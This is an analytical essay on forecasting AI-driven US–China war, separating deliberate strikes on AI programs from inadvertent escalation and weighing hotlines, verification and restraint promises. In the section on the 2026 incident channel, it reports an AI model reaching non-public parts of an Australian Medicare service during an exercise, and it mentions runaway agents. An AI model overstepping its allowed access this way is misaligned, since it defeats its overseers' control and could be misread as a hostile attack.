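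The model gives no probabilities because Baum and colleagues thought estimating them would take too much guesswork. They matched 60 historical incidents to the routes, but the counts don't measure each route's share of the risk. They searched harder for some types of incident than for others, and expect that they found a larger fraction of the American incidents than of those involving nuclear terrorism. Historians also disagree about how close any of the incidents came to war.

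"Intentional" in this model describes the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose a chatbot's error led A and B into a conventional war, and B, which was losing, deliberately fired a nuclear missile. This would count as intentional escalation in the model, even though the war began on the inadvertent pathway. The list can help check whether a forecaster has overlooked a way an AI-driven war could turn nuclear, but it can't show how likely either pathway is.

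### The 2024 survey of nuclear experts

Williams and colleagues surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The main question was whether, by 2045, "one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons" would kill more than 10 million people within five years. The median expert put the chance at 5 per cent and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. Among 401 members of the public, the median was 10 per cent.

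That question pools deliberate war with inadvertent escalation. Participants divided the risk among pairs of adversaries, such as Russia and NATO, and could have divided it among causes in the same way.

Another set of questions does separate the causes. It covers nuclear explosions before 2030, excluding tests, and uses definitions from the 2013 false-alarm model by Barrett and colleagues. An explosion is deliberate if the attacker acts on "accurate information about the state of affairs", inadvertent if the attacker wrongly believes it is already under attack, and accidental if the weapon explodes without direction from leaders. Participants also estimated how much each event would change their forecast of a catastrophe by 2045. The table gives the medians.

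| Type of explosion | Experts: chance by 2030 | Experts: change in catastrophe risk | Superforecasters: chance by 2030 | Superforecasters: change in catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 1.0% | 4 times | 0.5% | 6.7 times |
| Inadvertent | 1.3% | 3 times | 0.1% | 3 times |
| Accidental | 1.0% | None | 0.05% | None |

Dividing each of the three chances by their total gives rough shares of 30 per cent deliberate, 39 per cent inadvertent and 30 per cent accidental for the experts, and 77, 15 and 8 per cent for the superforecasters. The shares are rough because each median may come from a different person. The experts also disagreed widely. The middle half of their answers on deliberate explosions ranged from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

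Multiplying each chance by the change in risk gives the probability that, if a catastrophe happens by 2045, an explosion of that type will have occurred before 2030. The experts' figures are 4.0 per cent for a deliberate explosion and 3.9 per cent for an inadvertent one, and the superforecasters' are about 3.4 and 0.3 per cent. The experts therefore consider the two types about equally likely to precede a catastrophe, while the superforecasters consider a deliberate explosion about 11 times as likely to do so.

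It is hard to say which group to believe. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within six months. An earlier forecasting project, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent. Its forecasters thought an accident or a false alarm was the most likely route to nuclear escalation. That ranking is closer to the experts', though the forecasts concerned a particular crisis.

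Neither split applies directly to AI-driven conflict. The questions cover nuclear explosions anywhere in the world and exclude wars that stay conventional. The definitions also leave out a leader who launches because of a false report about a rival's AI program, since that leader would neither be acting on accurate information nor believe that an attack had begun.

Williams and colleagues supplied information sheets for a study of nuclear risk in general. AI appears in a question about a policy under which the five officially recognised nuclear powers would assess the use of AI in nuclear command and suspend high-risk uses. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster by 7 per cent. The policy might leave some AI risks in place, and might also help by getting rivals to cooperate, so the 20 per cent doesn't measure the share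 of nuclear risk that AI causes.

### War between the United States and China

*Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021) had a forecast of 15 per cent in November 2025 on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. *Will the US and China be at war by July 4th?*, on the play-money betting site Manifold, required a declared war or an "active, sustained military conflict" and excluded minor skirmishes and cyberwarfare. Metaculus also displayed a forecast about armed conflict with at least 100 deaths beside *Will a new war or a substantial escalation to a previous war* (2025). The table compares these with related forecasts.

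| Event involving the United States and China | Deadline | Chance | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared war or sustained conflict | July 4, 2026 | 1.7% | Manifold traders |
| Active warfare | Before 2027 | 2.5% | 294 on Metaculus |
| More than 500 deaths in one year | Before 2030 | 10% and 6% | Experts and superforecasters in the 2024 survey |
| War | Before 2035 | 15% | 575 on Metaculus |
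| War | Before 2050 | 15% | 60 on Metaculus |
| At least 100 deaths | Before 2050 | 49% | 87 on Metaculus |

All of these forecasts pool deliberate war with inadvertent escalation. The last two rows have the same deadline, but the lower threshold more than triples the figure, presumably because many forecasters can imagine a deadly naval clash that stops short of war. The two 15 per cent forecasts probably came from different people, so a reader should not subtract one from the other and infer that there is no risk between 2035 and 2050.

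A 15 per cent chance over about nine years is a hazard of roughly 0.018 a year, three times the illustrative 0.006 for the two pathways together. The figures are compatible because a war over Taiwan that had nothing to do with AI would also count towards the 15 per cent. In November 2025, the headlines next to the 2035 question concerned an arms sale to Taiwan, the wider rivalry and a Chinese threat to a US ally, and none mentioned AI. A forecaster who trusts the 15 per cent can use it as an upper limit on the chance of an AI-driven war between the two countries, since it covers all wars between them.

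PAX sapiens' *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026) gives a 2.0 per cent chance of a US–China nuclear exchange before 2030 if China takes control of Taiwan, and 1.5 per cent if it tries and fails. This breakdown by outcome helps in estimating how a Taiwan war might escalate, but it doesn't show whether the nuclear exchange would begin with a deliberate decision or a false alarm.

Forecasts of a third world war also fail to separate preventive war from inadvertent escalation. In November 2026, Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* stood at 22 per cent, with 3,300 forecasters. The factors listed as raising the risk included "AGI/ASI coming soon", which could mean fear of a rival's progress, faulty military software or both.

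Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* seems closer to the subject. The forecast was 10 per cent in October 2024 and 8 per cent a year later. However, the title connects the war to AGI only by date, so a world war over an unrelated dispute would fit it. The question is also a poor measure of the deliberate pathway, because the five years would never begin if a preventive strike stopped everyone from building AGI.

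### Attacks on AI facilities

Most forecasts about attacks on data centres specify the target but not the motive, so they don't isolate the deliberate pathway. Manifold's *Will we actually see someone bomb an AI datacenter before 2027?* stood at 7 per cent in June 2026, with three traders. Homemade bombs count, so one angry person could make it resolve yes. Manifold's *Will a data centre hosting AI be physically attacked* before the end of 2029 stood at 25 per cent in October 2025, and counts "any intentional act" that does enough damage or disrupts operations for long enough. These figures are almost no evidence of how likely governments are to attack data centres.

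Two other markets show how hard it is to write motive into a question. Manifold's *Will there be an airstrike on a datacenter before 2035?* excludes attacks that are part of an existing conflict with many kinds of target. Its creator added that condition after a trader pointed out that Russia seemed to have already hit a Ukrainian data centre. Manifold's *Will any data center be attacked to oppose AI development by 2030?* puts the motive in the title, but would also count an axe attack by a mob that hated one particular chatbot.

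In April 2026, Iranian news agencies reported that a US–Israeli airstrike had damaged a data centre at Sharif University in Tehran that supported Iran's national AI platform. Traders in both markets argued about whether it counted. One said the strike had singled out AI infrastructure, while another said the attackers were hitting Iran's capabilities in general. The person who wrote the 2030 question thought the strike opposed Iranian AI development, but was still undecided and admitted that it was hard to resolve a question by judging intentions.

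The markets stood at 68 per cent in May and 89 per cent in April, but both prices partly reflected guesses about how an author would rule on something that had already happened, so neither can be used as the chance of a future attack. The Sharif strike leaves the historical count of preventive attacks on AI programs at zero, because the war was already five weeks old and the reports that traders quoted described the target without giving the attackers' reason for choosing it.

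The best wording for the deliberate pathway comes from a Metaculus question that Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* reproduces. It resolves yes if, before 2030, one state commits or threatens aggression against another "explicitly due to" the other state's "real or supposed AI capability advances". The word "supposed" covers attacks based on bad intelligence, and "explicitly" means the judges don't have to guess at private motives. But a threat from a senior minister is enough for a yes, so the 59 per cent that Manifold showed in September 2025 is not a forecast of war. The wording would also miss an attack if the government hid its reason. No matching question covers the inadvertent pathway.

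### Recent surveys and studies of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. Participants forecast the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62 per cent among experts and 70 per cent among superforecasters. A war that began with a chatbot's mistake could count, but so could a cyberattack on a power grid, so the result can't be used to estimate the chance of war. An earlier survey in the same series covered security and geopolitics, and is more likely to include forecasts about AI and conflict.

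Other studies separate the routes but give no numbers. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), by researchers at RAND, considers several possibilities, including incorrect or hawkish advice from AI, and concludes that such scenarios are unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Kempkey and colleagues attach words such as "likely" to their pathways from small wars to great-power war, but explain that these words express confidence that a risk will rise, not how far. They do not estimate the risk of great-power war itself. Converting such words into percentages is also unsafe, because readers in a survey cited by Williams and colleagues took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

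*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) is a Carnegie Endowment pilot study of how forecasting might help manage escalation. It sets a good example by publishing its scenarios and assumptions exactly as participants received them. The scenarios describe crises in 2029 between the United States and China, North Korea or Russia. Because the forecasts start from a crisis that has already broken out, they could inform the last factor in the chain for inadvertent war, the chance that force leads to war, but they can't show how often AI would cause such a crisis.

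As of December 2026, a search found no published estimate that gives separate probabilities for deliberate and inadvertent war caused by AI. The search covered models of nuclear war, expert surveys and think-tank studies from 2024 to 2026, and questions on Metaculus, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. It was not exhaustive, and governments may have secret estimates.

### Two questions in place of one

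The Metaculus question on a US–China war before 2035 could become two questions with the same deadline and the same threshold for war. Both could use the threshold from the 2024 nuclear survey, which was more than 500 deaths in fighting between the two countries within one calendar year.

- Deliberate: Before 2035, will the United States and China begin a war in which the first use of force is an armed attack by one government on the other's AI program, with stopping or slowing that program as a main aim?
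- Inadvertent: Before 2035, will the United States and China begin a war in which a military AI system contributes to the first use of force through false output, an unintended action or an action that the other side misreads, when neither government has already ordered a major attack and neither is trying to stop the other's AI program?

"Armed attack" means bombs, missiles or troops. It is a proxy for the decision to accept war, which outsiders can't observe. Sabotage that grows into war is a hybrid that meets neither definition, so it needs its own question. An AI program includes the data centres that train advanced models, their power and cooling, and the plants that make their chips.

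The judges could accept as evidence an official statement by the government concerned, a published inquiry, or reports from two news organisations that each have their own sources. Separate sources matter because dozens of outlets can repeat one story, as they did with CNN's report on the Chinese ship. A RAND Forecasting Initiative question on AI-enabled cyberattacks is more lenient, accepting any credible report that explicitly calls an attack "AI-powered" or something similar. That makes it easy to resolve, but journalists use such labels loosely. The question on inadvertent escalation should require a description of what the AI system did.

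Suppose a forecaster accepts the 15 per cent for all US–China wars, and gives 1 per cent to the question about deliberate war and 2 per cent to the one about inadvertent war. The remaining 12 per cent covers wars with other causes, hybrids, and wars whose cause nobody can establish. Writing down that remainder makes it harder to mistake the 15 per cent for a forecast about AI.

### When the motive stays in dispute

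Public evidence may be misleading for years after a war begins. A government that bombed data centres to stop an AI program might call them military targets. A government that fired because of a software error might hide the error to avoid looking incompetent, while one that fired on purpose might blame its software.

One remedy is to resolve the questions twice, with a provisional answer a year after the war begins and a final one after five years. The early answer lets people score forecasts while they still remember their reasoning, and the later one allows time for inquiries and leaks. If the judges still disagree after five years, they can record probabilities, as for any case with an unclear motive.

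Waiting doesn't help if the evidence never comes out. Suppose the chance of an inadvertent war is 2 per cent, but governments would keep the AI error secret in 40 per cent of such wars. A well-calibrated forecast for the question as written would be 1.2 per cent. To get the chance of the war itself, a reader has to estimate how often the error would stay secret and, in this case, divide 1.2 by 0.6. The correction is probably larger for the inadvertent question than for the preventive one, because an attack on a data centre has a visible target, whereas the AI output an analyst saw may be recorded only in a classified log.

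## Choosing measures that lower the risk on each pathway

In the ten-year example with a dangerous two-year window, the chance of war was 11.0 per cent. On the deliberate pathway, a measure can lower that figure only by changing a term in the strike inequality:

q · s · L > C + r · W

As before, q is the perceived chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage, s is the share of that chance a strike would remove, L is the feared loss, and the right side is the expected loss from striking. To lower the risk on the inadvertent pathway, a measure has to reduce the number of dangerous incidents, or the chance that someone misreads one, that nobody catches the error, or that the resulting use of force leads to war.

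| Measure | What it should change | How it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Promises of restraint | Lower L | A later government breaks the promise |
| Verification | Lower q | Inspectors miss a secret program |
| Shared benefits | Lower L | The stronger state stops sharing |
| Resilience | Lower s and L | The rival strikes before the defences are ready |
| Human control of nuclear decisions | Less chance that force leads to nuclear war | The human acts on false information |
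| Checks on AI-produced intelligence | Less chance that an error goes uncaught | Commanders skip the check in a crisis |
| Rules for autonomous vehicles | Fewer incidents and misreadings | A government breaks the rules on purpose |
| Crisis channels | Less chance that force leads to war | Nobody answers |

### Promises of restraint

A state that seems about to overtake its rivals could promise not to use its new strength against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might make such a promise believable. It defines restraint as a decision not to threaten the survival of other countries, even with AI that would make it easy. The United States would keep building powerful AI, so q might not fall, but China's leaders would have less to fear from an American lead.

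Rivals need not believe the promise completely. Suppose a Chinese leader assigns a loss of 100 to an America that destroys the Chinese state and 30 to one that merely dominates, and thinks the first is 60 per cent likely. L is then 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 30 = 72. With q and s both at 0.7 and the expected loss from a strike at 25, striking looks worthwhile, because the benefit is about 35. If American promises cut the 60 per cent to 20, L falls to 44 and the benefit to about 22. The leader holds back, despite still seeing a one-in-five chance of the worst outcome. (These values, like the others used below to test measures, are illustrative.)

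Reassurance is much harder if the rival is already sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. With q and s at 0.9, the same promise leaves the benefit at about 36, and the leader strikes. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not be enough for a rival certain of both American dominance and American hostility, but they think real governments will be less certain.

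Most ways of backing up a promise prove little, because an aggressive government would use them too. Suppose such a government expects to gain 100 by turning its AI on its rivals. It would give up 10 on a gesture of goodwill if that kept them from attacking before it was ready. If it broke a public vow and lost 10 in reputation, it would still gain 90. Patell and Guest think escrow is more promising. The United States would give up control of some assets and recover them only if it kept its word. But those assets would have to be worth more than 100, and if AI brought explosive growth, a sum that looks enormous today might later be trivial.

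A president can also sincerely promise restraint and then lose an election, or find overwhelming power more tempting than expected.

A more ambitious idea is to make the threat impossible to carry out. Developers could train American AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, and put that rule in the model specification, the document that sets out how a system should behave. Nobody yet knows how to make such refusals reliable, and anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) can cheaply remove them with further training. A system that refused might still help build a successor without this restriction. Patell and Guest doubt that any one measure would be adequate and suggest combining several.

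All of these are American promises to America's rivals, so they address the risk of a strike by a state that has fallen behind. If Burdette and Demelash are right that a state is more likely to attack to protect its own monopoly on AGI, American leaders may be the ones who need reassurance, which American promises can't provide.

### Verification and shared benefits

Verification lets a rival check a promise instead of trusting it. As Patell and Guest explain, the rival would have to confirm that the AI systems it knows about lack dangerous abilities or would refuse to use them, and that no other powerful systems exist. The first is hard because the tools are immature and developers want to protect their secrets. The second might require tracking much of the country's computing power. Limits on AI systems are also incomplete, because a system that could not plan an attack might still help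 scientists invent something that could be used in one.

Imperfect inspection can still lower q. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the rival has a secret program, and that any such program would succeed. Inspectors who would find a secret program 70 per cent of the time look and find nothing. The leader's estimate should fall to

0.4 × 0.3 / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6) ≈ 0.17

Inspectors also learn where facilities are, which helps an attacker. If they find no secret program, q falls from 0.4 to 0.17. With L at 100, the benefit of a strike then drops from 20 to about 12, even if better targeting raises s from 0.5 to 0.7. But if they find a secret program, q rises to 1 and the benefit rises to 70.

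Giving rivals a share of what AI produces can also lower L. Patell and Guest suggest that American diplomats could emphasise uses that would benefit everyone, such as eradicating diseases. But for a leader with q at 0.8, s at 0.7 and an expected loss from striking of 25, L has to fall from 100 to below 45 before holding back looks better than striking. New medicines alone are unlikely to offset more than half of the loss a government fears from a rival's military dominance.

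Promises to share later run into the commitment problem again, because the stronger state could stop sharing. Sharing now is more believable. The stronger state could give its rival access to advanced models or chips, much as European powers once allowed each other compensating gains. But chips also help the recipient catch up, which could alarm a leading state that values its monopoly. Sharing medical discoveries or cheap energy technology would raise that problem less, but would also do less to reassure the recipient's military planners.

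### Resilience to a rival's lead

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to live through the transition to AGI, whoever leads it, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and would develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. The strategy is modeled on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Missile submarines, for example, reduced both the reward for striking first and the fear of falling behind.

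The strategy's two parts affect different leaders. A resilient American AI industry lowers s for anyone thinking of attacking it. American defences against a rival's AI lower L for the American president, who can tolerate a Chinese lead if it would not be decisive. The strategy therefore discourages strikes by either side and doesn't depend on trust, which is an advantage over promises of restraint.

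The main weakness of dispersing data centres is timing. For a leader with q at 0.8, s at 0.7, L at 100 and an expected loss from striking of 25, a strike today has a net value of 31. If the rival disperses its data centres and s falls to 0.3, the net value drops to -1, so a leader who sees the construction under way has a reason to attack before it is finished. With q at only 0.2, a strike today would have a benefit of 14, which is less than the expected loss, so striking would not be worthwhile before or after the work. The rival should therefore disperse while its program still looks unimpressive, although that is when the spending is hardest to justify.

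Defences can also look like preparations for attack. A system that finds and disables hostile AI agents needs access to the networks where those agents run, and a rival could reasonably suspect that the same access would let the United States disable other systems.

### Human control and checks on AI output

At a meeting in Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They made this commitment publicly but did not define human control or provide for inspections. The commitment covers only part of the last factor in the chain, the case in which a machine launches nuclear weapons by itself. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system had misread a radar signal would still be complying with it.

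Some automation may also make leaders more patient. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on it, argued that it reduced the pressure to launch on a doubtful warning, because leaders could wait and still count on retaliation. This is plausible, but Perimeter kept human operators in the process. A fully automatic system would remove the person who might notice that the warning was false. Secure submarines also give leaders the same ability to wait, with less risk.

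Checks on AI-produced intelligence are more relevant to the spring 2026 incident, in which American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error. Requiring every report to identify the passages AI wrote and link each claim to its original source would have exposed the error earlier. For any operation that involves force, a second analyst could work from the original material without seeing the AI summary, which would keep the two reviewers from making the same mistake.

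The rule should apply only before an operation that could start a fight because, as military commanders may object, checking takes time and a ship can leave the area while analysts argue. It should have no exception for emergencies. In the earlier example with four incidents in calm periods and four in crises, the yearly rate of inadvertent war was about 0.0082, and the calm periods contributed only 0.0001 of it. A check that halved uncaught errors in calm periods but lapsed in crises would lower the total by less than 1 per cent, whereas one that worked only in crises would lower it by nearly half.

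### Rules for autonomous vehicles

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. In the 1960s, ships and aircraft of the two navies had often harassed each other at close range. Under the 1972 agreement, both navies had to keep their distance, signal their intentions and refrain from simulating attacks. Their officers also had to meet every year to review complaints.

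An agreement on autonomous vehicles could set minimum distances among drones and crewed ships, require a signal when a vehicle is operating autonomously, and give each side a procedure for reporting that it has lost control of one. Minimum distances would reduce incidents by keeping drones that react to each other from colliding. Prompt reports of lost control would make each side less likely to misread the other's actions.

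This approach is useful because it governs what vehicles do rather than how their software works. A Chinese captain can measure how close an American drone has come without seeing its code, so compliance is much easier to check than a promise about an AI model. But this focus on behavior means the agreement would not cover a chatbot's false report, or a vehicle that kept its distance while collecting data for an attack. A government could also break the rules on purpose and blame a malfunction. Yearly meetings would help a little, because the excuse would become less believable each time a navy repeated it.

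### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on two channels at their Washington summit in September 2026. One will handle AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The other is for military crises, and the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications and prevention between their armed forces. The Chinese statement on the memorandum gave few details, and agreeing to sign it does not in itself create a working channel.

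The two governments also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence". China's commerce ministry said the first session had already taken place during trade talks that month (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House promised the next session "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

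It is unclear whether that session took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported on November 17 that neither government had announced a date. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but the account does not mention a dialogue session. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", which the Chinese account does not include. On November 24, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion article, still described the session as due that month. A non-exhaustive search in early December found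 no report that officials had held it. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects the leaders to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A forecaster should record the session as unconfirmed, not cancelled, and check again after that summit.

The incident channel seems intended mainly for AI that escapes control or falls into the wrong hands. In *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a story in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named runaway agents and non-state actors as risks that the US and China should agree on how to handle. The channel could help prevent inadvertent war. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. If a similar agent had entered a Chinese military network, Beijing might have mistaken it for an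 American attack, and a quick warning from Washington could have prevented that mistake.

The channel would have done nothing to stop the planned boarding in spring 2026. American officials did not know until late in the process that they had made an error, so they had nothing to report. The channel might have helped after a boarding, if Washington had been willing to admit the mistake. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough for the two governments to report to each other. EconoTimes adds that the public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

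A hotline is likely to have little effect on the deliberate pathway. It can correct an error, but in the data-centre case the attacking government had its facts right.

### How well hotlines and incident agreements have worked

The best evidence that incident agreements work comes from the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. In 1985 John Lehman, then US Navy Secretary, said that incidents with the Soviet navy were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Détente, which began at about the same time as the agreement, may explain some of the fall, but probably not all of it, because relations were poor again by the early 1980s and the navies still held their yearly meetings. Lehman's navy was a party to the agreement and didn't publish the figures outsiders would need to test his claim properly.

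The agreement did not prevent deliberate clashes. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to protest their presence in waters that Moscow claimed. American experience with China is even less encouraging. The two countries agreed on rules for encounters in the air and at sea in 2014, but in 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft over two years, more than in the previous decade. The Pentagon is an interested party, but if its figures are even roughly right, the rules did not restrain a government that wanted to push American aircraft away.

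The evidence on hotlines is mostly anecdotal. Washington and Moscow set up their direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty* during the Six-Day War, President Johnson used the line as intended, to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to help the ship, not to join the fighting. Two days later, the Soviet premier used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop. Johnson's message may have prevented a misunderstanding, but nobody knows what Moscow would have done without it.

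Hotlines also fail when one side does not want to talk. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority in Beijing. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. Political disputes also interrupt formal talks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), China did not follow up on its November 2023 nuclear talks with the United States because it objected to arms transfers to Taiwan, and Washington ended its strategic dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine. The three countries announced a new dialogue on nuclear risks on November 19, 2026, but did not set out any steps.

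The absence of war between nuclear powers adds almost nothing to this evidence. If the 1972 agreement halved the hazard of inadvertent war from 0.004 a year to 0.002, the chance of 54 years without such a war would rise only from about 81 to 90 per cent. A forecaster could reasonably assume that incident rules reduce the number of dangerous encounters between navies that both want to avoid them, and that hotlines modestly reduce the last factor. There is no good basis for assuming a reduction as large as a half.

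### Halving one risk at a time

A half is still a convenient figure for comparing measures. The table applies it to the hazards in the ten-year example.

| Change | Deliberate | Inadvertent | Total | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.080 | 0.116 | 11.0% |
| Halve the inadvertent hazard | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.076 | 7.3% |
| Halve the deliberate hazard | 0.018 | 0.080 | 0.098 | 9.3% |
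| Halve both (pooled model) | 0.018 | 0.040 | 0.058 | 5.6% |

An official with only a pooled model might learn that a package of promises and inspections halves the risk of AI-driven war, and expect the chance of war to fall to 5.6 per cent. If the package affects only the deliberate pathway, the chance falls to 9.3 per cent, and the official has overestimated the benefit by a factor of more than three. The official would also overestimate the benefit of a package of intelligence checks and incident rules, though by less. Worse, the official has no reason to adopt both packages, since either one seems to address the whole risk.

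The ranking of the two packages depends on when they take effect. Over the whole decade, halving the inadvertent hazard lowers the total by 0.040, while halving the deliberate hazard lowers it by only 0.018. Within the two-year window, halving the deliberate hazard has a slightly larger effect, 0.010 compared with 0.008. Patell and Guest's hardware mechanisms, which would keep AI systems from having certain abilities, could take several years to develop, whereas a rule about labelling AI-written intelligence could start next month. If the hardware mechanisms arrived after the window had closed, they would miss more than half of the deliberate hazard.

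### Measures that pull in opposite directions

Proposals such as MAIM would use threats of sabotage to discourage a race for AI dominance. To keep the threat believable, each side has to probe the other's networks and stay ready to act. Commanders then have more signals to misread, and any unexplained power cut at a data centre could look like an attack. Suppose the threat halves the deliberate hazard to 0.018 but raises the inadvertent hazard by a quarter to 0.100. The total hazard is then 0.118 and the chance of war is 11.1 per cent, slightly higher than without the threat. If the deliberate hazard is halved, the threat lowers the chance of war only when the inadvertent hazard rises by less than 22.5 per cent.

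The balance would improve if the threat applied only during the two-year window. It would then lower the deliberate hazard by 0.010 and raise the inadvertent one by 0.004, and the chance of war would fall to 10.4 per cent. But gaining access to a rival's networks can take years, so a government that started only when the window opened might be too late.

These figures leave out sabotage that grows into war. Including these hybrid cases raised the chance of war in the ten-year example to 14.1 per cent. If the threat of sabotage worked well enough to halve the number of attempts, the chance would fall to 12.7 per cent, even with the extra incidents. If governments had to carry out the threat repeatedly to keep it believable, and attempts rose by half, the chance would be 15.8 per cent. Supporters and critics of MAIM could usefully argue about how often governments would attempt sabotage, because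 that determines whether the proposal makes war more likely.

American limits on chip exports to China have a similar problem. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect new limits to test the improvement in relations. Suppose each government thinks the other has a 40 per cent chance of a decisive advantage, and a strike would halve that chance. With L at 100 and an expected loss of 25 from striking, neither strikes, because the benefit is 20. If export limits lower the American estimate to 20 per cent but raise the Chinese one to 60, the benefit falls to 10 for Washington and rises to 30 for Beijing, making a strike worthwhile for Beijing.

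Openness about AI progress can correct a false fear or confirm a true one. Suppose a leader will strike if q is above about 0.36, and thinks the rival's program is equally likely to have a 10 or a 70 per cent chance of success. The leader's estimate of q is then 0.4, so without more information the leader strikes. If the rival reveals the truth, the leader strikes only if the figure is 70 per cent, which halves the probability of a strike. If the possibilities are instead 10 and 50 per cent, the estimate is 0.3 and the leader holds back, but revealing the truth raises the probability of a strike from zero to one half. Openness therefore helps most when a leader is already frightened enough to attack, and can do harm when the leader is not.

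The kind of information a government shares matters as much as the amount. A government that explains how it tests a model for dangerous behaviour could help others avoid accidents without revealing how close it is to a breakthrough. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described talks in which the two countries would share testing methods and set up a direct way to warn of serious incidents. Both measures could reduce errors on the inadvertent pathway while giving Beijing little information about whether it had reason to strike.
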